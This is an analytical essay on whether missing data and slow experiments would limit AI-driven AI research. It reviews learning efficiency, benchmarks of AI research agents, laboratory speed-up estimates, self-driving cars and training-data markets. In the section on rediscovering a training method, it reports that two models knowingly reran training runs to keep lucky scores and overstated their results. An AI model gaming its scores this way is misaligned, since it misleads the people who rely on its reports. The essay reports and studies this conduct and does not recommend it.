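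Forethought sees four ways to get such a learner. Researchers could find algorithms that learn more from each example during training, though Forethought is unsure whether these alone would match people. They could improve models' ability to learn quickly from material in their context, perhaps by letting them build up internal "thoughts" that aren't limited to words. They could use AI to turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice. Or they could have many AIs search in parallel for an entirely new approach. Humans show that a far more efficient learner is possible, but that doesn't mean any of these routes will lead to one soon.

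The impressive examples of transfer are famous successes, and other methods have transferred poorly. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, researchers spent years publishing optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training) that beat the standard one, Adam, on some narrow test. Leading developers still widely use Adam more than a decade after its invention. Millidge adds that older reinforcement learning programs relied on replaying stored experience and estimating how promising each situation was, but these techniques did worse than simpler methods when developers tried them on language models. He also spent a long time on learning rules modelled on the brain, which worked in small networks but failed in large ones. Learning algorithms seem to transfer better than trained networks do, but much less reliably than the transformer's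 history suggests.

So the researchers would have to test each candidate, and Reed doubts that they could do this properly without a varied set of real problems, which he says evolution had. Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution, because it never selected for skill at algebra and still produced a learner that could do it. Both have a point, since human learning transferred to tasks that played no part in its evolution, but it developed through contact with a real and very varied world.

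Forethought proposes developing a learner on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. Researchers might develop it on coding and mathematics, for example, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government computer system. They would also test it on a few physical tasks.

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose one learner beats another by 2 points on average, but its advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over *n* tasks then has a standard error of 20/√n points, so it would take about 400 different tasks to bring the error down to 1 point and be fairly confident that the first learner is better. More data on the same few tasks wouldn't help. But a learner that needed a thousandth of the data would stand out after a handful of tasks,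 and Forethought has that kind of breakthrough in mind.

Reed's worry applies more strongly to features that all digital tasks share. On a computer, results usually arrive quickly and the learner can restart a failed attempt from the same position. A learner that relied on this could do well on every digital test and badly in a workshop, where it couldn't restore a ruined part. Another thousand digital tasks wouldn't reveal the problem, but a few dozen varied physical tasks probably would. Reed's argument therefore supports regular contact with the outside world, but a company could arrange that without first deploying its AI throughout the economy. Even a better learner would have nothing to learn from where no data exist, which is Reed's other objection.

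### The falling apple

Even a perfect learner could extract only what its data contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, thinks people badly underestimate how much data contain. In his story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker, and the flickers encode a series of pictures from another universe, sent ten years apart. The story's human physicists, who include many Einsteins, work out the other universe's physics from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

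He accepts that each new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits before compression, and the equations of general relativity take far fewer to write down. By this count, three frames contain more than enough bits to identify those equations.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* that most of those bits are useless for the purpose. After a few frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the next thousand add almost nothing. A video of two falling apples shows them moving towards the ground but not towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

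Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a gravitational force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move them just over a nanometre, which is much too small for a webcam to detect. titotal's estimate, about the width of an atom, is roughly ten times too low. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this force. To measure the force between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with 160-kilogram balls and shield it from moving air.

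Several other theories fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Bayes' rule shows why more video wouldn't settle the matter:

new odds = old odds × P(video | first theory) / P(video | second theory)

If both theories predict the same video, the fraction is 1, so a superintelligence that started out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler theory would still be at 1,000 to 1 after three frames or three million. To separate Newton's theory from Einstein's, astronomers needed precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending near the Sun. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer-generated, so no theory of gravity was involved in producing them.

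titotal reads Yudkowsky as claiming that the superintelligence would give general relativity a decent probability, and against that claim the reply succeeds. A weaker claim survives, as titotal partly grants. Mathematicians had invented the geometry that Einstein used before any observation called for it, so a superintelligence might well write down his theory as one possibility among a great many. That would be useful, because someone who already has the rival theories can work out which experiment would separate them and skip the rest. titotal agrees that an AI with the results of humanity's experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. It would still have needed the results. For a theory of gravity, that means telescopes and a balance like Cavendish's, but for a theory of how networks learn, many of the deciding experiments are training runs, which a data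 centre can carry out for itself.

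## Whether AI research can be learned from the data that exist

A data centre can carry out thousands of training runs, but someone has to decide which ones should get the chips and interpret the results. An AI that took over AI research would need that judgement as well as the ability to write code. Reed thinks the data needed to teach this judgement are missing, and Forethought accepts that this could delay the start of an intelligence explosion.

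### What the record leaves out

Programming is the best recorded part of AI research, and the part that AI has taken over most. Clark reports that the great majority of people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly have AI write the tests too.

Papers are also plentiful, but they describe finished work. A typical paper presents the experiments that supported its conclusion and leaves out the ideas its authors abandoned and why they abandoned them. Running a large project leaves traces in messages and meetings, which companies keep private. Even a complete record wouldn't show how a different research plan would have turned out, because nobody can rerun a laboratory's year the way they can rerun old code with one line changed.

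The research group Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are the group's own judgement. A shortage of data could affect only a few of the research tasks, but a company that had automated all but five tasks would still have to wait for people to do those five.

Choosing what to work on seems to be one of the harder parts of research to learn from existing data. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models with the work of human researchers in four fields. The models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the literature a field later used, and 18% at stating the ideas it later pursued. They identified a field's topics and methods well enough but rarely arrived at its concrete plans. This is roughly what one would expect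 if the models had learned from many finished papers but no records of research meetings.

An AI with better ideas than people would also match them poorly, so a low match isn't necessarily a fault. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the worst marks to the AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The experts were only predicting success, and they may share their field's blind spots. Someone would have to carry out a sample of the unusual proposals to find out whether the experts were right.

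### Better data or better algorithms

The history of the field may also show what AI research depends on. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability, through either better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

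The range is wide because the evidence is poor. To estimate the rate, researchers need to know how much computing each past model used, how capable it was and when it came out. Companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare models released years apart. The published estimates for pretraining, including their margins of error, run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. One of them assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is false and could make its growth rate wrong by a factor of up to nine.

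A tenfold gain in software efficiency each year also seems too large to be explained by the inventions that produced it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Their designs differ in several ways but have a great deal in common.

Epoch AI says Beren Millidge makes the best case that most of the gain came from data. Developers who once trained on raw web pages now filter and rewrite the text, choose the mixture carefully and aim much of it at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Models can also learn from other models using little computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and needed 3% as much computing to train.

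A second explanation is that some inventions help more as models get larger. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when researchers trained both with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. A laboratory that only trained larger models would therefore seem to improve its software every year, even if it invented nothing. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold gain is a very long extrapolation. The researchers' method also accounts for progress of only about 2.23 times a year.

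The review treats both explanations as important but leaves open whether either fits the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' output and still found very fast progress, which is evidence against Millidge's explanation. But models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which supports it.

The answer affects which shortage a self-improving AI would face. If better data account for half of a tenfold annual gain on a logarithmic scale, an AI that could no longer improve its data would still progress about 3.2-fold a year. If they account for three quarters, it would progress about 1.8-fold. If most progress instead came from training larger models, the AI would run short of chips first. Epoch AI notes that data gains may depend less on scale, in which case better RL environments alone might conceivably drive an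 intelligence explosion.

How worrying the data explanation is depends on where the better data came from. Filtering web pages takes computing and some cleverness, and automated researchers could do more of it. The most capable system can't learn from a larger model, because none exists. The trend is most vulnerable where it relied on expertise that companies bought from people. That expertise was supplied steadily in the past, so anyone who extends the trend into a period of automated research assumes either that people will supply it much faster or that AI can produce something as good. Nobody has published a breakdown of the gains by these three sources, which would be more useful than another estimate of the total.

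The scale explanation also suggests that a few ideas account for most algorithmic progress. In those experiments, most of the improvement came from two changes, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data introduced with Chinchilla. If this pattern holds more generally, there are only a few past examples from which to learn how to recognise such ideas early.

### Two unpublished questions

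*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a whole research project. The agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. One question was how language models take on personas and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its usual data. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' attempts.

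Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days (including a one-day extension), thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and several AI tools that reviewed drafts. The human authors scored the results from 1 to 6, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to the experts' own early ideas. The agents did worse when those ideas produced bad results. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. The tables agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, using small tests that couldn't have shown whether the approaches worked. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that the detector it was trying to build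 was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

A lack of feedback doesn't explain this well. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the one outside tool that was lenient. The feedback was imperfect because it listed fatal flaws among minor ones. Both papers also deserved rejection, so without running the reviewing tool on a few good papers, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised bad work or rejected everything.

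A lack of experience fits the results better. The agents did well at the parts of research that papers describe and badly at deciding what to do after a first idea fails, which papers mostly omit. But both agents also exceeded the paper's length limit, and one never used a review tool it had been told to use. A shortage of data about research doesn't explain these mistakes, since page limits are not tacit knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues attribute them to agents losing track of instructions over long sessions. A software bug also wiped one agent's working memory fourteen times and the other's five times, although the agent with fewer interruptions made the same kinds of mistake.

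One could tell these causes apart by giving a fresh copy of the model the rejected draft, the reviews and the remaining budget, and asking it only whether to continue or start again. If the copy chose well, the model had the judgement but the long session had stopped it from using it. If the copy chose badly but improved after reading detailed records of how researchers abandoned failing projects, the model had lacked experience.

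A repeat of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had much the same result, so the failure wasn't limited to one model. But two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. In AI as Normal Technology, they expect fast progress on narrow goals that a computer can check, such as efficiency, but don't think it will lead to runaway self-improvement.

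### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a clearer target. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

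On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. Over equal training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. That result may understate what the model could do, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the one that scored highest by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models were deliberately selecting noisy winners, the problem described earlier. In a loop without people, the next generation would have inherited a useless method and a report that it worked.

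The test exposed a problem with reliability, but unreliable scores don't explain why neither model found a good method. Epoch AI got better evidence about that from two newer models, which came out before it finished the work and whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Showing Fable 5 the paper didn't close the gap either.

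Supplying the idea wasn't enough, so the models evidently also lacked some of the skill needed to make it work, or the persistence to keep going after early failures. A shortage of data could still be the cause, because papers rarely describe every adjustment that was made. One way to test this would be to give the same paper and 3,000 GPU-hours to human engineers who hadn't worked on it. If they also fell short, the paper would be missing something, whereas if they succeeded, they would have a skill that the models hadn't learned. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, and others might be easier or harder to rediscover.

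### Choosing experiments when the score is known

AI already does better than experts at some research work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks include selecting training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs it and reports the results. Programming skill therefore matters much less than the choice of experiment.

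Each participant could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much chip time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / model's chip time

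The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The quality of the final results has risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because scores usually climb quickly and then level off. On the flat part of the curve, a slightly better model reaches the expert's final score far sooner but doesn't end up far above it. An intelligence explosion would need results to get better as well as faster.

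Some of the same models also took the other two tests, so comparing the results is more informative than any one test alone. Opus 4.8, which failed on both unpublished questions, has a multiplier of 0.84 here, close to the best human experts. Fable 5.1, which gave up on SDPO, has a multiplier of about 1.7. The same models can therefore look like experts or beginners depending on what the organisers provide.

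| Test | What the AI received | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and its data | A fast, accurate score | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, score withheld | A problem and training data | Only tests the AI made itself | Efficiency roughly halved |
| Owen and Bye | A goal and a method to beat | Scores that varied by chance | At best 15% of the human gain |
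| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | Reviews by other AI systems | Both papers rejected |

The second row is the closest to a direct test of how much reliable feedback matters. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data in four of the tasks. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also kept their scores, so the comparison is unfair to the models. The models coped by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 usually built them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden set, which worked better than reusing its training data, as Opus 4.5 tended to do. If poor feedback roughly halves the multiplier, it makes these models less efficient but doesn't by itself explain two rejected papers.

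None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained none either, as 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip probably isn't enough for anyone to invent much. The result leaves open whether models could invent something if they had to, and SDPO suggests that inventing is harder for them.

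The strongest human participants first measured how much their scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point to check how much of a result was luck. Its predecessor, Fable 5, did rerun experiments in Epoch AI's test, but to get a lucky result. Statistics textbooks explain at length how to measure random variation, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 seldom did it. A laboratory could fix much of the problem by requiring repeat runs.

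More reasoning may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down a predicted result and decided what outcome would make it stop. Its efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, although the margin of error includes no improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation in the results allows. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

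Those 1,173 descriptions and outcomes include failed experiments, which the published record lacks. A company whose agents run experiments all day collects such examples automatically and could train its next model on them. It therefore seems that an AI could learn to judge single experiments from its own experience in a data centre. Choosing a research direction is harder to learn this way, because it may take a year to find out whether a direction was good, and each direction provides only one example.

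*TasteVal* doesn't measure the choice of problems, and forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and assumed that the unmeasured parts of research judgement improve as fast as the measured part. The chance that better judgement alone produces ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the rejected papers are a reason to doubt its assumption.

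### The pace of whole laboratories

Tests of single projects can't measure how much AI speeds up a company where people still make the important decisions. METR examined this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

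METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for 80% of it. If so, the company would be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6. That is a large effect, but far smaller than the twelvefold gain that staff reported in polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

The estimate could be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, and an earlier company estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, which outsiders can't resolve from the public version.

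The assessment provides little evidence about whether AI has learned the unrecorded parts of research, because Anthropic's people were doing those parts. METR found that AI mostly assists researchers and contributes less by working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The assessment does show that automating the well-recorded parts can speed up a leading laboratory considerably, even if the rest still needs people.

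Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

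The company's account changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The work may have sped up in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the phrase loosely to mean any help from AI. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index might have missed gains in the newest models, as an index of Anthropic's public models would have.

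The two companies' figures do not necessarily conflict. They come from different indices, and a steady rise can hide a real speed-up if progress is also getting harder. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the public evidence on automated AI research for depending almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Scoring both companies' unreleased models on the same tests, and reporting their computing budgets with the results, would remove much of the ambiguity.

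DeepMind's 88% could also help to show what its AI lacks. Each time a person redirects an agent, the company can record what the agent proposed and what an experienced researcher preferred, a kind of judgement that papers leave out. If the agents mainly lack experience, training on these records should make corrections rarer and research faster. If the problem is unreliable feedback, the agents may instead learn to propose whatever their reviewers approve, and corrections would become rarer without research getting faster.

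## How fast the world can supply new experience

An AI company can record its own researchers at any time, but to learn most other work, its models need experience from factories, roads, shops and hospitals. How long it takes to gather that experience depends largely on whether many people or machines can do so at once.

### Parallel and serial experience

A thousand drivers can collect a thousand hours of driving in one hour. Experience like this is parallel. Other experience is serial, because one event is slow or because each event has to finish before the next can start. If a drug takes five years to show its effect, a trial takes five years however many patients join. Suppose a learner needs W hours of experience, *n* people or machines collect it, and the longest chain of events that has to happen in order takes L hours. Then

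time needed ≥ the larger of W/n and L

A company can shrink W/n by paying for more collectors. To shrink L, it needs a different method.

A trial can sometimes be shortened by enrolling more people. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year, a trial with 10,000 patients will record about 200 heart attacks in two years, and a trial with 20,000 will record about 200 in one year. But the shorter trial can't reveal a side effect that appears only in the second year.

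Running extra experiments in parallel can also replace some of the steps in a sequence. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses that stops a cell culture from growing, and each test takes a month. It can test one dose at a time and halve the range after each result, or test several doses at once.

| Doses tested at once | Months | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
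| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Cutting the time from ten months to three takes only 17 extra tests, while cutting it from two months to one takes 937. The method works only because the laboratory can list every possible answer in advance. If researchers need the result of the first experiment to think of the second, they can't run both at the same time, however much equipment they have.

### A thousand people for four months

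Forethought argues that collecting experience of ordinary jobs would be quick if the whole world cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would produce about 333 person-years of experience, which Forethought rounds to 300, or roughly eight full careers.

Money would not be an obstacle. If the economy has about 1,000 distinct jobs, the plan needs a million people, less than 1% of the American workforce. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion. By comparison, Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

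But the recordings would miss some rare and seasonal events. In 333 person-years, an event that happens to a worker once a decade should appear about 33 times, while an accident that happens once in 1,000 working years has a 72% chance of not appearing. Recording more people would make rare accidents more likely to appear, but it wouldn't capture seasonal events outside the recording period. Recordings of a million shopkeepers from January to April would still contain no Christmas rush.

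The cameras would capture many five-year projects at every stage, but none from the first decision to the final result, so a learner would struggle to tell which early decisions had worked. Old emails and accounts could fill in part of the history.

A camera also records what an engineer did but not why. Reed considers a version of the plan meant to fix this, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the work and answers the AI's questions. Transformer reports that he would still expect to need months of recordings to begin with. If each attempt to use them took six months and the first five failed, the work would take three years, about the delay he predicts. But attempts could overlap, because the cameras can keep running while researchers work out what went wrong. An AI that was much better at research might also need fewer attempts.

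Forethought answers that people learn from messy data too, and it assumes that by this stage AI will learn at least as efficiently as they do. But apprentices also try things and somebody corrects them, whereas a recording can't respond to the learner. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this problem with recorded traffic. If the simulated car brakes or swerves, the other cars carry on as they did in the recording. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the other traffic reacts. A similar simulation of a hospital ward would need a good model of how patients and nurses respond, and the recordings might not be enough to build one. If they weren't, the AI would have to practise on real wards, under supervision.

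Some roles have only one holder, such as the manager of a particular factory, so AI can't learn them by recording many people at once. Forethought accepts that AI would have to shadow that person as an apprentice does, which would be slower.

### Two decades of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are probably the best-documented case of AI learning from the physical world. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Both improved in a loop. As the cars drove better, they could use harder roads, which provided better data for improving them further. The process took hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much developers could expand testing from one round to the next.

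Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. The project became Waymo, which had completed its first million miles with no human driver by early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). Its driverless total was 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million at the end of June. At that rate, the fleet drives 1.3 million miles in less than three days. Experience was scarce for most of the project's history but became plentiful within about three years of the cars driving alone.

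Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows why trust took so long. If a car has a fatal accident with probability *r* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than *r*, a developer needs enough accident-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to do that. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

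Waymo's total is now nearly 275 million miles, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. It can already draw conclusions about more common events, and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar reduction of 81%, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The study, published in July 2026, covers driving from 2021 to 2024, so it appeared at least a year and a half after the driving it assessed.

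A teenager who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Showing that a new kind of driver is as safe as the average person requires more than 400,000 times that distance. People accept teenagers on the road because they know how millions of earlier teenagers drove. A new AI system has no such record, and a major change to its software makes any record it has built up less relevant. Even a very efficient learner would face this problem, since learning a skill quickly doesn't prove to anyone else that the skill is reliable.

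A shortage of ordinary driving data doesn't explain the delay well, because Tesla collected billions of miles of it by leaving a person in charge of the car. Developers had less experience with rare dangers, and Waymo says nobody can find every such case on the road. Its automated critic, a separate AI system that looks for bad driving, examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Immature technology also accounts for many of the early years. When Google started its self-driving project in 2009, the deep-learning methods that modern self-driving cars rely on were barely in use, and driving more miles would not have produced them.

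So safety seems to have been the main limit in the later years, partly because it restricted how quickly the cars could gather experience. That makes the cars a good guide to surgery or flying, but a poor one to preparing slides, where a mistake wastes an hour, or to most AI research, where a failed training run usually wastes only computing time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even in booking travel, mistakes are too costly for agents to learn easily by doing it. But a customer can check a booking before paying, much as Tesla's drivers can take the wheel, and each correction gives the company more data.

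Robots are further behind than self-driving cars. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel observes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would gather a million hours in 50 days. If the systems needed a billion hours, the same robots would take 137 years, while a million robots would take 50 days. Unless learning becomes more efficient, the supply of robot experience may depend on how fast factories can build robots.

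### The market for training data

AI companies buy much of the experience they can't get from their own work. Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Barber and Denain cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year, but it may have spent much less. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expects AI laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would probably leave Anthropic's spending well below $1 billion.

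The people Barber and Denain interviewed put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. A practice copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. A company that spent $1 billion on tasks alone could buy 500,000 to 5 million of them. Mechanize estimates that training on each task uses about $2,400 of computing, which is often more than the task itself costs. A cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste much more money than its price.

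Suppliers disagree about what limits production. McIntyre blames a shortage of experts, but a founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. Both could be right, because McIntyre needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, who are much rarer than experts in fields such as accounting. One researcher also worried about how to make sure that contractors aren't using language models to do the work. A company that failed to catch this would be paying for a model's output instead of human experience.

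AI could greatly speed up parts of this business. It can build imitation websites and look for ways to cheat a grader, a search that now takes many rounds. But it can't invent what an experienced accountant knows about a client's habits, so experts' time would account for more of the remaining delay as the software work got faster.

Products already in use can supply some of the missing experience. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn data from its users into training tasks. Anthropic has also partnered with Benchling, whose software biologists use to organise their work. These arrangements supply problems from real work without a separate project to record it, but only from people who already use the product.

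### Data that companies won't share

Companies hold many of the best records of how people work and guard them from competitors. Forethought says that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

A high enough price might change this. Suppose a manufacturer expects to make $1 billion in future profits, while its data would be worth $5 billion to an AI company that could sell a model trained on it throughout the industry. Any price between those figures would leave both better off, and Forethought suggests that the AI company could pay with its own shares. Bargaining should be easier when several firms hold similar data. If the AI company needs records from only two of ten manufacturers, each has a reason to sell before the others do. A firm with unique knowledge can hold out for almost the full $5 billion. It can also refuse to sell, and Forethought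 grants that some chief executives would, because they want to run their own business.

Forethought thinks private models, each trained for a single firm, are a more convincing solution. If a thousand firms each had a year of records and insisted on a private model, there would be a thousand models with one year of experience each, instead of one model with a thousand years. A model that learned more efficiently would lose less, since it might need only one year of experience.

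These deals could still fail. A firm may not trust the AI company to keep its promises, its employees may resist training their replacements, and the law may restrict the use of customers' data. Even willing firms often keep records on paper or in separate machines, and somebody has to work out what the numbers refer to. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so an AI may have to learn complex work separately in each one.

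Forethought expects competition to overcome most of the resistance to adopting AI, because once one company in an industry does so, its rivals will find it hard to hold out. That seems likely in online retail, where a slower firm can lose its customers within months. The argument is less convincing for a tax office or a town's only hospital, which can refuse for years without losing customers to a rival.

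### Experiments that take time

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei expects AI to transform science quickly but concedes that slow experiments will limit the pace. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that they would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. He is open to a thousand years of progress in that period but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year.

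His reason is that experiments take time and researchers have to run them in sequence, learning from each result before designing the next. He calls this an "unavoidable constant delay" but thinks massively parallel work may still be possible. In the earlier formula, AI would make *n* enormous while L fell much more slowly.

Automated laboratories could shorten L somewhat. Amodei expects AI to control laboratory robots, or to tell people which experiments to run. Suppose one round of an experiment takes 14 days. The cells grow for five days, and people spend the other nine preparing samples, reading results and deciding what to try next. A perfect automated laboratory would cut the round to five days, and ten successive rounds from 140 days to 50. It could also run more cultures at once and perhaps need fewer rounds, as in the search for a dose. Shortening a round below five days would require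 making the cells grow faster or learning the same thing without growing them.

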